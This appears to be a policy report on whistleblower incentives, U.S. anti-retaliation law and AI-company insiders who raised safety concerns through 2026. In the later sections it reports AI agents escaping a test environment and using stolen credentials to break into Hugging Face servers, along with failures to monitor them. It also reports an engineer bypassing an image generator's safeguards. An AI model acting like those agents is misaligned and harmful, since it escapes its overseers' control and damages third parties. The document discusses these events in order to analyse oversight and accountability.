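Rewards for external reports can also affect whether employees report internally first. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), the chance of an internal report rises as the external reward grows, then falls to zero. A moderate reward may make managers take internal warnings seriously, because they know the employee could report externally, while a very large one gives the employee a reason to skip the internal warning. Losing these warnings could seriously harm product safety, since the company can often fix the product fastest. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, add that companies may avoid hiring people who seem likely to report them.

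Givati's model describes a company that knowingly breaks the law after weighing the gain against the penalty. It fits Parke-Davis, which had a sales plan for unapproved uses, better than GM, where the engineers did not realise that the ignition switch disabled the airbags. Nobody can deter a mistake of that kind, and a reward would help only by encouraging someone who noticed it to report it.

### One employee's decision

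The same reasoning can be applied to a single employee, with conscience included. Suppose that a person reports if

M + pA > rL

where M is the moral value of reporting, expressed in money, p is the chance of an award, A is its size, r is the chance of retaliation and L is the resulting loss. M is the amount that the person would be willing to give up in order to have reported.

A hypothetical senior engineer who reports an offence has a 60% chance of retaliation that would cost them $3 million over their career. The offence would bring a $1 million penalty, and the engineer has a one in ten chance of receiving 20% of it as an award. The expected award is 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000, and the expected loss is 0.6 × $3 million = $1.8 million. The engineer will report only if doing the right thing is worth more than $1.78 million to them. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

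| Change | Expected award | Expected loss | M must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $1.8 million | $1.78 million |
| Chance of an award is 50% | $100,000 | $1.8 million | $1.7 million |
| Chance of retaliation is 25% | $20,000 | $750,000 | $730,000 |
| Chance of retaliation is 10% | $20,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 |
| Loss is $300,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $160,000 |
| Penalty is $100 million | $2 million | $1.8 million | Nothing |

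The award hardly matters when the penalty is small. Halving the chance of retaliation would be worth $900,000 to the engineer, 45 times the whole expected award. With the original figures, the penalty would have to exceed $90 million before the award alone would lead someone with no moral motive to report. Even then, many people would value a one in ten chance of $20 million at much less than $2 million, particularly if they had a mortgage to pay in the meantime.

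The 60% figure comes from the famous cases that Beri and Baker studied and may be too high for ordinary employees. It also covers everything from harassment to dismissal, while a $3 million loss implies the end of a career. Employers unjustly dismissed only 20–30% of the people in those cases, so 25% is a more suitable figure for a loss of that size. The loss could be larger at a frontier developer, where an employee may stand to lose valuable company shares.

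The inputs also affect each other. M probably depends on whether the report will work, so an agency that investigates competently raises both p and M.

### From students to engineers

In Schmolke and Utikal's game, a third of the players reported with no incentive, so the satisfaction of reporting was worth at least the 30 cents it cost them. This doesn't show how many would have paid €3,000, let alone given up a career. The games are better at showing whether something affects reporting than how large the effect would be in a company. A reward that left beneficiaries with a net gain of 20 cents raised their reporting rate from 12% to 44%, but this doesn't let us predict how many engineers would report for $200,000.

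Some results might reverse outside the laboratory. In a 2016 experiment by Bryan Stikeleather about theft from a company, better-paid employees were more likely to report the thief, which protected the employer who paid them well. An engineer who reports a defect that the employer is hiding acts against that employer, and might see a generous salary as a reason to keep quiet.

Neither of the reward experiments included a manager who could retaliate. Players knew exactly what reporting would cost them, paid it at once and faced no later consequences. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) studied 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and found that similar factors shaped hypothetical and real decisions to report, but that employees underestimated how strongly retaliation would affect them. Experiments without retaliation therefore probably overstate the power of rewards relative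 to protection for an engineer whose career is at risk.

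## How retaliation claims fared under earlier laws

Since the 1970s, Congress has banned retaliation against whistleblowers in one industry after another, and each year thousands of workers ask the government to enforce those bans. About a quarter of them reach a settlement, but very few win a ruling, and a contested case can last more than a decade.

### One industry at a time

Congress often protected whistleblowers after a scandal. In 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant at the energy company Enron, warned its chief executive about false accounting. Her supervisor tried to fire her, and Enron asked its outside lawyers whether it could. They replied in a letter that neither Texas law nor any federal statute protected her (Moberly 2012, *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*). The letter outraged senators when it became public, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it illegal for publicly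 traded companies to fire employees for such warnings.

The consumer product law of 2008 followed recalls of toys coated in lead paint, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the financial crisis. Congress protected car industry workers in 2012, after Toyota recalled millions of cars that could accelerate unexpectedly. But Congress passed the nuclear law in 1978, a year before the industry's best-known American accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The table gives the main current rules.

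| Law | Workers protected | What they may report | To whom | Time to complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1978 | Staff of plant operators and their contractors | Breaches of nuclear safety law | Employer, regulator or Congress | 180 days |
| Aviation, 2000 | Staff of airlines and their contractors, and of aircraft makers since 2020 | Breaches of aviation safety rules | Employer or federal government | 90 days |
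| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Supervisor, federal agency or Congress | 180 days |
| Consumer products, 2008 | Staff of makers, distributors and retailers | Breaches of product safety law | Employer, federal government or state attorney general | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Employees who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | SEC | Usually six years |
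| Motor vehicles, 2012 | Staff of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers | Defects and breaches of vehicle safety rules | Employer or Department of Transportation | 180 days |

Under all six laws, employees can get their jobs back with lost pay, and Dodd-Frank doubles the lost pay. The motor vehicle law is the best suited to dangerous products because it covers reports of defects without requiring an engineer to name a rule that the defect breaks. The aviation law did not cover aircraft makers until after the 737 MAX crashes.

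Workers in other industries can fall back on the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers most private employers. But it protects complaints about dangers to workers, not customers. Workers have only 30 days to file a claim, and only the Labor Department can take it to court.

### Trevor Murray's claim

Trevor Murray's case shows how long a claim can take. He was a strategist at the Swiss bank UBS and wrote research for customers on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that the research was independent. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to make it more favourable to their business. He told his supervisor, who advised him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him from his post, despite having recently given him a strong review.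 UBS fired him in 2012, which it said was part of a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025).

An employee in Murray's position must first complain to OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles retaliation claims under 25 laws. Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers, outlines the process in *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. An investigator checks that the complaint meets the law's basic conditions, asks the employer for its side and lets the employee reply. The investigator may then interview witnesses and read documents before deciding whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated.

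The employee must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer can still win if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee without the report. Suppose a company has to cut ten jobs and dismisses its ten lowest-ranked engineers. One engineer was twelfth from the bottom, but fell to ninth after she reported a defect and her manager began to find her difficult. Her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company has no defence because it would otherwise have kept her. If she had been fifth from the bottom before the report, the company could use her old ranking in its defence.

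Either side can challenge OSHA's decision before a Labor Department administrative law judge, who hears the case afresh. Either side can then appeal to the department's review board and, after that, to a federal appeals court. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee can also move the claim to a federal trial court if the department has not finished within 180 days, as Murray did.

A jury found for Murray in 2017, and UBS was ordered to pay him $903,300 plus $1.77 million for his legal bills, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). The federal appeals court in New York overturned the verdict in 2022 because the jury had not had to find that UBS intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024, but the appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025 because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the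 report "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The court held that a contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal.

Murray's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to intervene again. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) said that eight other appeals courts used the definition that the New York court had rejected, but the justices declined to take the case. Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026) reports that a judge ordered a new trial in February 2026 and dismissed the case in March, after the two sides settled. UBS had fired Murray 14 years earlier. The legal bills were nearly twice the award, so few employees could pursue such a case unless a lawyer agreed to wait for payment.

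### Three Supreme Court rulings

Under the 2024 ruling in Murray's case, employees need to prove that their employer treated them worse because of their report, but not that a manager bore them ill will. This helps employees because they rarely have evidence of what a manager felt. The ruling probably also helps people who report dangerous products, since Sarbanes-Oxley borrowed its test from the aviation law, and the consumer product and motor vehicle laws use much the same one.

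*Lawson v. FMR* (2014) extended Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections to employees of private companies that work for listed ones. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that ran Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds had to report to the SEC but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Without the ruling, almost nobody who knew about a fraud in them would have been protected. The ruling also covers outside accountants and lawyers, who often see a listed company's records, but some lower courts have refused to apply it when a contractor's employee reports wrongdoing unrelated to the listed company.

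In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC, which made the law much less useful to people who report internally. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its filing deadline.

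An employee who earned $200,000 a year and was out of work for two years could recover $400,000 in lost pay under Sarbanes-Oxley and $800,000 under Dodd-Frank. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a client to write to the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time. Most employees tell a manager first and see a lawyer only when things go wrong, so the ruling denies them the stronger protection. It also gives employees who know the law a reason not to let the company fix the problem first.

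### How often employees win

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) covers every decision the Labor Department made on Sarbanes-Oxley claims in the law's first three years, more than 700 in all. OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges did so in 6 of 93, or 6.5%. In roughly the same period, airline employees won 9.8% of their cases at OSHA, and nuclear employees won 2.9%.

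Most of the employees lost before anyone had determined why their employer dismissed them. In two-thirds of the cases that employers won at OSHA, the agency relied at least partly on a legal ground, such as a late complaint or an employer that the law did not cover. Judges did so in 95% of their decisions for employers. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the filing deadline, which was 90 days until Congress doubled it in 2010.

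In cases decided on the cause of the dismissal, employees won 10.7% of the time at OSHA and 55.6% before the judges. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying a test that Congress had designed to favour employees. The judges' figure appears to come from only five wins in nine cases, which weakens the comparison. But in 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general found serious faults in OSHA's investigations. About 80% of those it examined lacked at least one essential element, and in 23% the investigator had not formally interviewed the person who complained.

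Employees then fared worse at OSHA, which decided 488 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in a row for employers between fiscal years 2006 and 2008. By the end of 2011, employees had won 1.8% of the 1,260 claims OSHA had decided since the law took effect.

More recent results come from OSHA's published statistics. The table adds up its decisions for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Law | Ruling for employee | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court | Total |
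|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 2 | 43 | 91 | 23 | 159 |
| Aviation | 13 | 81 | 330 | 60 | 484 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 9 | 156 | 466 | 172 | 803 |
| Consumer products | 0 | 3 | 18 | 4 | 25 |
| Motor vehicles | 0 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 33 |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 203 | 4,570 | 10,808 | 3,422 | 19,003 |

Employees won 9 of the 475 Sarbanes-Oxley claims that OSHA ruled on, or 1.9%, almost the same rate as up to 2011. The longer deadline and wider coverage do not seem to have changed how often employees win. Settlements rose from 12% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases in Moberly's study to 19%.

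Settlements make the win rate hard to interpret. An employer with a weak defence has good reason to settle, which removes strong claims from the cases that OSHA decides. An employer may also pay a small sum to get rid of a claim it would have won. Strong claims may also move to court, and OSHA's figures do not include what happens to them there. Moberly asked for the settlement amounts, but the department refused to release them. Overall, about one in four complainants got something, but nobody outside the government can tell how much it was worth.

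The two laws written for ordinary dangerous products have hardly been tested. OSHA finished only 58 cases under them in six years, although millions of people in the United States make and sell cars, toys and appliances. Retaliation may be rare in those industries, but it seems at least as likely that few workers there have heard of the laws.

### Delay

Sarbanes-Oxley gives OSHA 60 days to investigate a retaliation complaint, and other laws allow 30 or 90. Investigations took an average of 279 days in early 2020, up from 150 in 2010, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2020). Investigators said they could handle about 20 open cases at once, but some had 45. The inspector general warned that workers suffer emotionally and financially during delays, and that evidence and witnesses can disappear.

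OSHA has since reduced its backlog. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA said the average age of its open cases fell from 187 days in 2024 to 151 in 2025, after special teams worked through the oldest ones. This figure measures how long unfinished cases have been waiting, so it can't be compared directly with the 279 days. The improvement may be hard to sustain, since staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025.

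The same request proposed moving responsibility for every law except the Occupational Safety and Health Act to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with 38 of the 114 staff, or one third. Those laws account for about 30% of complaints, but officials told government auditors in 2009 that one Sarbanes-Oxley case could take as much work as two to six ordinary workplace safety cases. If that is still true, the new office would start understaffed.

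### Contracts that stop people reporting

A ban on retaliation does little for employees who believe they have signed away the right to report. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had silenced, but KBR still paid $130,000. The SEC's ability to act on the wording alone is a strength of the rule, because people silenced by such statements rarely report it.

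The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, an energy technology company, paid $225,000 over severance agreements that let employees report to the SEC but made them give up any reward. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) reports that a 2024 complaint by insiders about OpenAI's contracts raised the same objection and alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

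Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would still allow a contract that forbids an engineer to tell a journalist that a product is dangerous. Under a separate 2016 federal law, the Institute for Law & AI explains, people cannot be sued or prosecuted for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That law would not protect an engineer who reports a danger that is legal, either.

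### Kim Gwang-ho and the Hyundai engines

Congress created the reward programme for vehicle defects in 2015, after the scandals over GM's ignition switches and Takata's exploding airbags. When an insider's information leads to more than $1 million in penalties, the programme pays the insider between 10% and 30% of the amount collected. The first award, $24 million, went to Kim Gwang-ho, who had worked at Hyundai for about 25 years.

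Metal debris left over from manufacturing could block the flow of oil in some Hyundai and Kia engines, which could then seize or catch fire while the car was moving. Hyundai recalled about 470,000 cars in the United States in 2015. Kim concluded from internal documents that the recall was too small, and in August 2016 he took them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in Washington. Hyundai fired him that November for leaking trade secrets, but a South Korean government commission later ordered the company to take him back.

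In March 2017 Hyundai and Kia recalled about 1.2 million more cars in the United States. The regulator later concluded that the two companies had been too slow to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles in all. In 2020 they agreed to penalties nominally worth $210 million, with $81 million due in cash upfront. The rest was either required spending on safety or due only if they broke the agreement. Kim received the maximum 30% of the $81 million, or $24.3 million.

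Kim received a reward even though American law probably would not have protected him from retaliation. Administrative law judges have consistently rejected Sarbanes-Oxley claims from people who work abroad, and an American agency could hardly have ordered Hyundai to reinstate an engineer in South Korea. Kim also benefited from reporting to an agency that could demand a recall, which is probably why the cars were repaired years before he received the money.

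### Late compensation or unseen deterrence

Defenders of these laws can dispute the easy conclusion that they mostly compensate a few people late, because the record includes only retaliation that happened. If a company's lawyer tells a manager not to fire an engineer, there is no claim to count. The win rate might even be low because the laws work well, since employers would avoid the most blatant retaliation and the remaining claims would be weak.

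Enron's letter is good evidence that some companies check the law before they act. Enron asked whether it could fire Watkins, and after 2002 an honest lawyer would have had to give a different answer. Conn Maciel Carey still advises employers to train managers about retaliation and to consult lawyers early. It also advises them to document their decisions against employees carefully, which may prevent an unfair dismissal or merely make one easier to defend.

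There is little wider evidence that these laws deter retaliation. In a survey that Moberly cites, the share of American employees who said they had suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct rose from 12% in 2007 to 22% in 2011, when more laws protected them than ever before. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed a smaller share of corporate frauds after Sarbanes-Oxley than before it. However, finance professionals in an experiment were much more willing to report a hypothetical fraud if the researchers had told them about the law's protection. None of these findings shows what would have happened without the laws. The low win rate is not good evidence of deterrence either, since so many employees in Moberly's study lost because they missed deadlines or the law did not cover their case.

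The laws probably prevent some dismissals, mainly at large companies where a lawyer reviews the decision first. They are likely to do less about poor reviews and exclusion from meetings, which managers can impose without asking anyone. For an employee deciding whether to report a danger, the delay in getting back pay may matter as much as the odds of winning it, because money that arrives after several years cannot cover the mortgage in the meantime. Unemployment benefits start within weeks of a dismissal, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers complained more when those benefits rose.

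## What has happened to AI insiders who raised concerns

Most disputes between AI companies and insiders who raised concerns have never reached a hearing. The evidence is mostly statements from the two sides, documents that one of them chose to release, and press reports with unnamed sources. This evidence usually shows what the insider warned about, but it is much less clear on why the company dismissed them or whether the warning changed a product.

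### Timnit Gebru at Google and Shane Jones at Microsoft

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. These risks included the models' energy use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions and said that if Google would not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

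Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, said that she had resigned, and that the paper left out recent work on reducing the harms it described. The two sides largely agree about the e-mails and disagree mainly about whether to call the result a firing or a resignation. Google's chief executive apologised that her departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company. The paper came out in March 2021, but Google is not known to have changed a product because of it.

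Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that he could get around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own product. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI. He posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the tool, then deleted it at the request of Microsoft's lawyers. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024 and to the FTC and Microsoft's board in March, saying that the product made violent and sexual images even from innocent requests.

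OpenAI said Jones's technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it had proper internal channels for such concerns. But within days of a CNBC report that reproduced some of his tests, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used. Anyone could type the same prompts and get similar pictures, so the company could not easily treat his complaint as a difference of opinion.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

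Most AI dangers are harder to demonstrate than a harmful image, so the public depends more on what former staff are free to say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales where staff cashed in their equity. The agreement prohibited signers from revealing that it existed.

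Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as its models became more capable. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. Sophie Zhang had turned down about $64,000 from Facebook to remain free to criticize it, but that was extra money, while OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that Kokotajlo had already earned.

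The news site Vox revealed the contracts on 17 May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the power did not come from a mistake in a single form letter. Within a week OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and had released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, and Kokotajlo kept his stake.

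OpenAI said it had never taken equity back, but this is weak reassurance because the threat could have silenced people without being carried out. The secrecy clause also made it hard for outsiders to learn how many people had signed. Several safety researchers left in the same months, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future, more powerful AI. *OpenAI Exodus* treats their departures as part of a larger pattern. Some of the others gave no reason for leaving, which could mean that they had no complaint or that they had signed.

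### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI also dismissed two researchers that April. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview two months later. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology, and after a serious security incident he shared it with some board members. The company gave him a warning. It said it fired him for sending a document about safety planning to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had first removed anything sensitive, that such sharing was normal, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of warned again.

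The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had still not responded more than a week later. That July, the company told the *New York Times* that the former employee's concerns had not led to his departure, and that it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. Neither side released the document or the memo. Both agree that he sent something outside the company, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have fired him for sending it if he had never written to the board.

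### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers, endorsed the letter.

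VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces the text. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

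OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. A week earlier, it had announced a new safety committee that included some of its own directors.

The letter did not describe a particular model or incident, so a regulator could not have investigated it the way it might investigate a report of a failed test. The signatories may have left out details because of the confidentiality rules they were criticising. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes the letter as part of a cycle already seen at Meta and Google, in which a company sets up an idealistic team, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, and breaks it up after its members speak out.

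In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that insiders had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI said that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Press coverage had led the company to drop the terms Vox exposed in a week, so the complaint cannot have caused that change.

The complaint helped keep Congress interested. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five senators asked whether OpenAI followed the rules on retaliation and reporting channels that it imposed on its suppliers. Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman about the company's treatment of whistleblowers. Another senator asked for records of employees' requests to disclose information, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. A count of those requests would have been valuable because it would have included people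 who asked permission and then stayed silent.

### Beiermeister, Coxon and the resignations of 2026

Ryan Beiermeister led product policy at OpenAI. She warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this completely false. The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

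What happened to adult mode is little help in deciding between them. OpenAI postponed it that March, saying it had higher priorities. Her objections may have contributed to the delay, but other people had also objected. The company's records of the discrimination complaint would be better evidence, particularly if they showed who made it and whether that person had a stake in adult mode.

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week that February, several of them very publicly. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes that said "the world is in peril". Another explained their decision in the *New York Times*. Hirschman would have called these public departures exit combined with voice. OpenAI's old contracts would have made them expensive for its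 employees.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build more powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that his warning reached people outside the field, including lawmakers.

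The timing of Coxon's resignation also helps explain the attention he received. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Kokotajlo had warned the public about what future systems might do, but Coxon resigned after an actual break-in had been made public. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter in July calling for slower development.

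On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI, following a similar move by Anthropic. NPR describes the promise as a response to the safety concerns in general. Coxon may have hastened it, but his influence is hard to separate from that of the break-in and the mass letter.

The letter also shows how much had changed since 2024, when only 13 people signed and about half hid their names. A company can dismiss a handful of critics much more easily than a thousand, so each signatory faces less risk. But a text that a thousand people will sign is unlikely to contain the specific evidence a regulator needs.

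### Two warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The clearest warning about a particular danger came from two OpenAI employees whose names are not public. Months before the break-in, they told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that relays this account from the *New York Times*. OpenAI had written to the leader of that congressional group about its security in August but had not mentioned the warnings.

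If the account is right, the case resembles that of Robbie Miller's e-mail at Uber. The employees reported a weakness in how the company supervised its tests, executives with the power to fix it put the schedule first, and the tests then caused harm. OpenAI has since provided some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. It ran the records of the break-in through new monitoring software, which flagged the problem more than 30 hours ahead.

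This result probably overstates how well the new software works, since OpenAI built it after learning what the agents had done. A fairer test would also include records from many ordinary days, to measure how often the software raises false alarms. Even so, 30 hours would have given staff plenty of time to stop a test.

### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

After the break-in, OpenAI gave two outside groups six days to examine its internal records. They were METR, a non-profit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees: Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

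All three had recently written publicly about AI safety. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Three weeks later a security guard walked him out of the building. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the company, and each described the reason OpenAI had given for dismissing them. The table draws on their posts as reported by NPR and by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

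| | Reason that OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail account | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she later asked its IT staff to remove it |

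Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said the company had punished them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also denied telling the news site *The Information* about concerns that OpenAI might find its newest model, Astra, hard to monitor.

OpenAI said on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found that the AI safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. It told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo that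 the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which were to ensure models can still be monitored, keep working with outside evaluators, and protect open discussion.

Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Police had also recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI therefore had a reason unrelated to its critics to tighten security.

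### What would settle the dispute

OpenAI accuses the three of "mishandling" information, and they answer that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Both could be true, because someone can break a rule without passing on a secret, for example by opening an e-mail account they no longer need or by discussing work in an app that the company does not control.

The two sides disagree about the motive for the dismissals. OpenAI's explanation has been vague and not entirely consistent. Its first statement to the news agency AFP, on 1 October, mentioned work with an outside evaluator, which Korbak says was the only reason he heard. When the company spoke to Forlini a week later, it did not link the dismissals to METR. Shifting reasons can be a sign of pretext, but a company may also say little about former staff because it fears a lawsuit or wants to protect their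 privacy.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side, because a leaker would use them but a researcher might also use them out of ordinary caution. Redwood was one of the groups OpenAI had invited to read its records, so some of the conversations with Greenblatt may have been part of the job. If OpenAI ever wrote down what staff could tell METR and Redwood, that document would be the most important evidence.

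Labor Department investigators ask whether a report contributed to a dismissal, and whether the employer would have dismissed the person anyway. These are good questions here too, whether or not a statute protects the three. (Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, doubts that any does if they told only private groups.) Four kinds of evidence would help to answer them:

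- Computer logs could show whether Wang opened the executive's messages after her recruiting work ended, and which files Korbak and Balesni copied or sent.
- Greenblatt could describe what they told him, even if the messages are gone.
- Internal e-mails could show who opened the investigation and when. An inquiry that began with a stolen design would support OpenAI, while one that began as a search for people criticising its monitoring would support the researchers.
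- Personnel records could show how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If ten engineers with no public views on safety used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the rule alone would not explain the dismissals.

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, sent the company 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November, including what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. California's attorney general and the FTC had already opened inquiries into safety at OpenAI. Both can demand documents, but their inquiries concern the company's models, not its personnel decisions.

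Aschenbrenner's dismissal makes the researchers' account somewhat more believable, because OpenAI again removed safety staff over contact with outside researchers. But the pattern could also be innocent, since safety researchers often work with people at other organisations and so have more chances to break a confidentiality rule than engineers who talk only to colleagues. Retaliation is a reasonable suspicion, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

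Colleagues have to decide whether to speak without proof of why others were dismissed. Steven Oakley at GM became cautious just because he believed that the company had punished his predecessor. OpenAI's employees also can't tell from its public statements which contacts with an evaluator are safe, so the most careful choice is to have none. Koch (2026), a supporter of AI whistleblowers, argues in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves.

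### How far the warnings got

The table shows how far each case got along the chain from danger to repair. "Reported" means the warning is not known to have gone past the third step, and "believed" means some recipient took it seriously.

| Case | Kind of warning | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | Internal report | Reported; Google rejected the paper |
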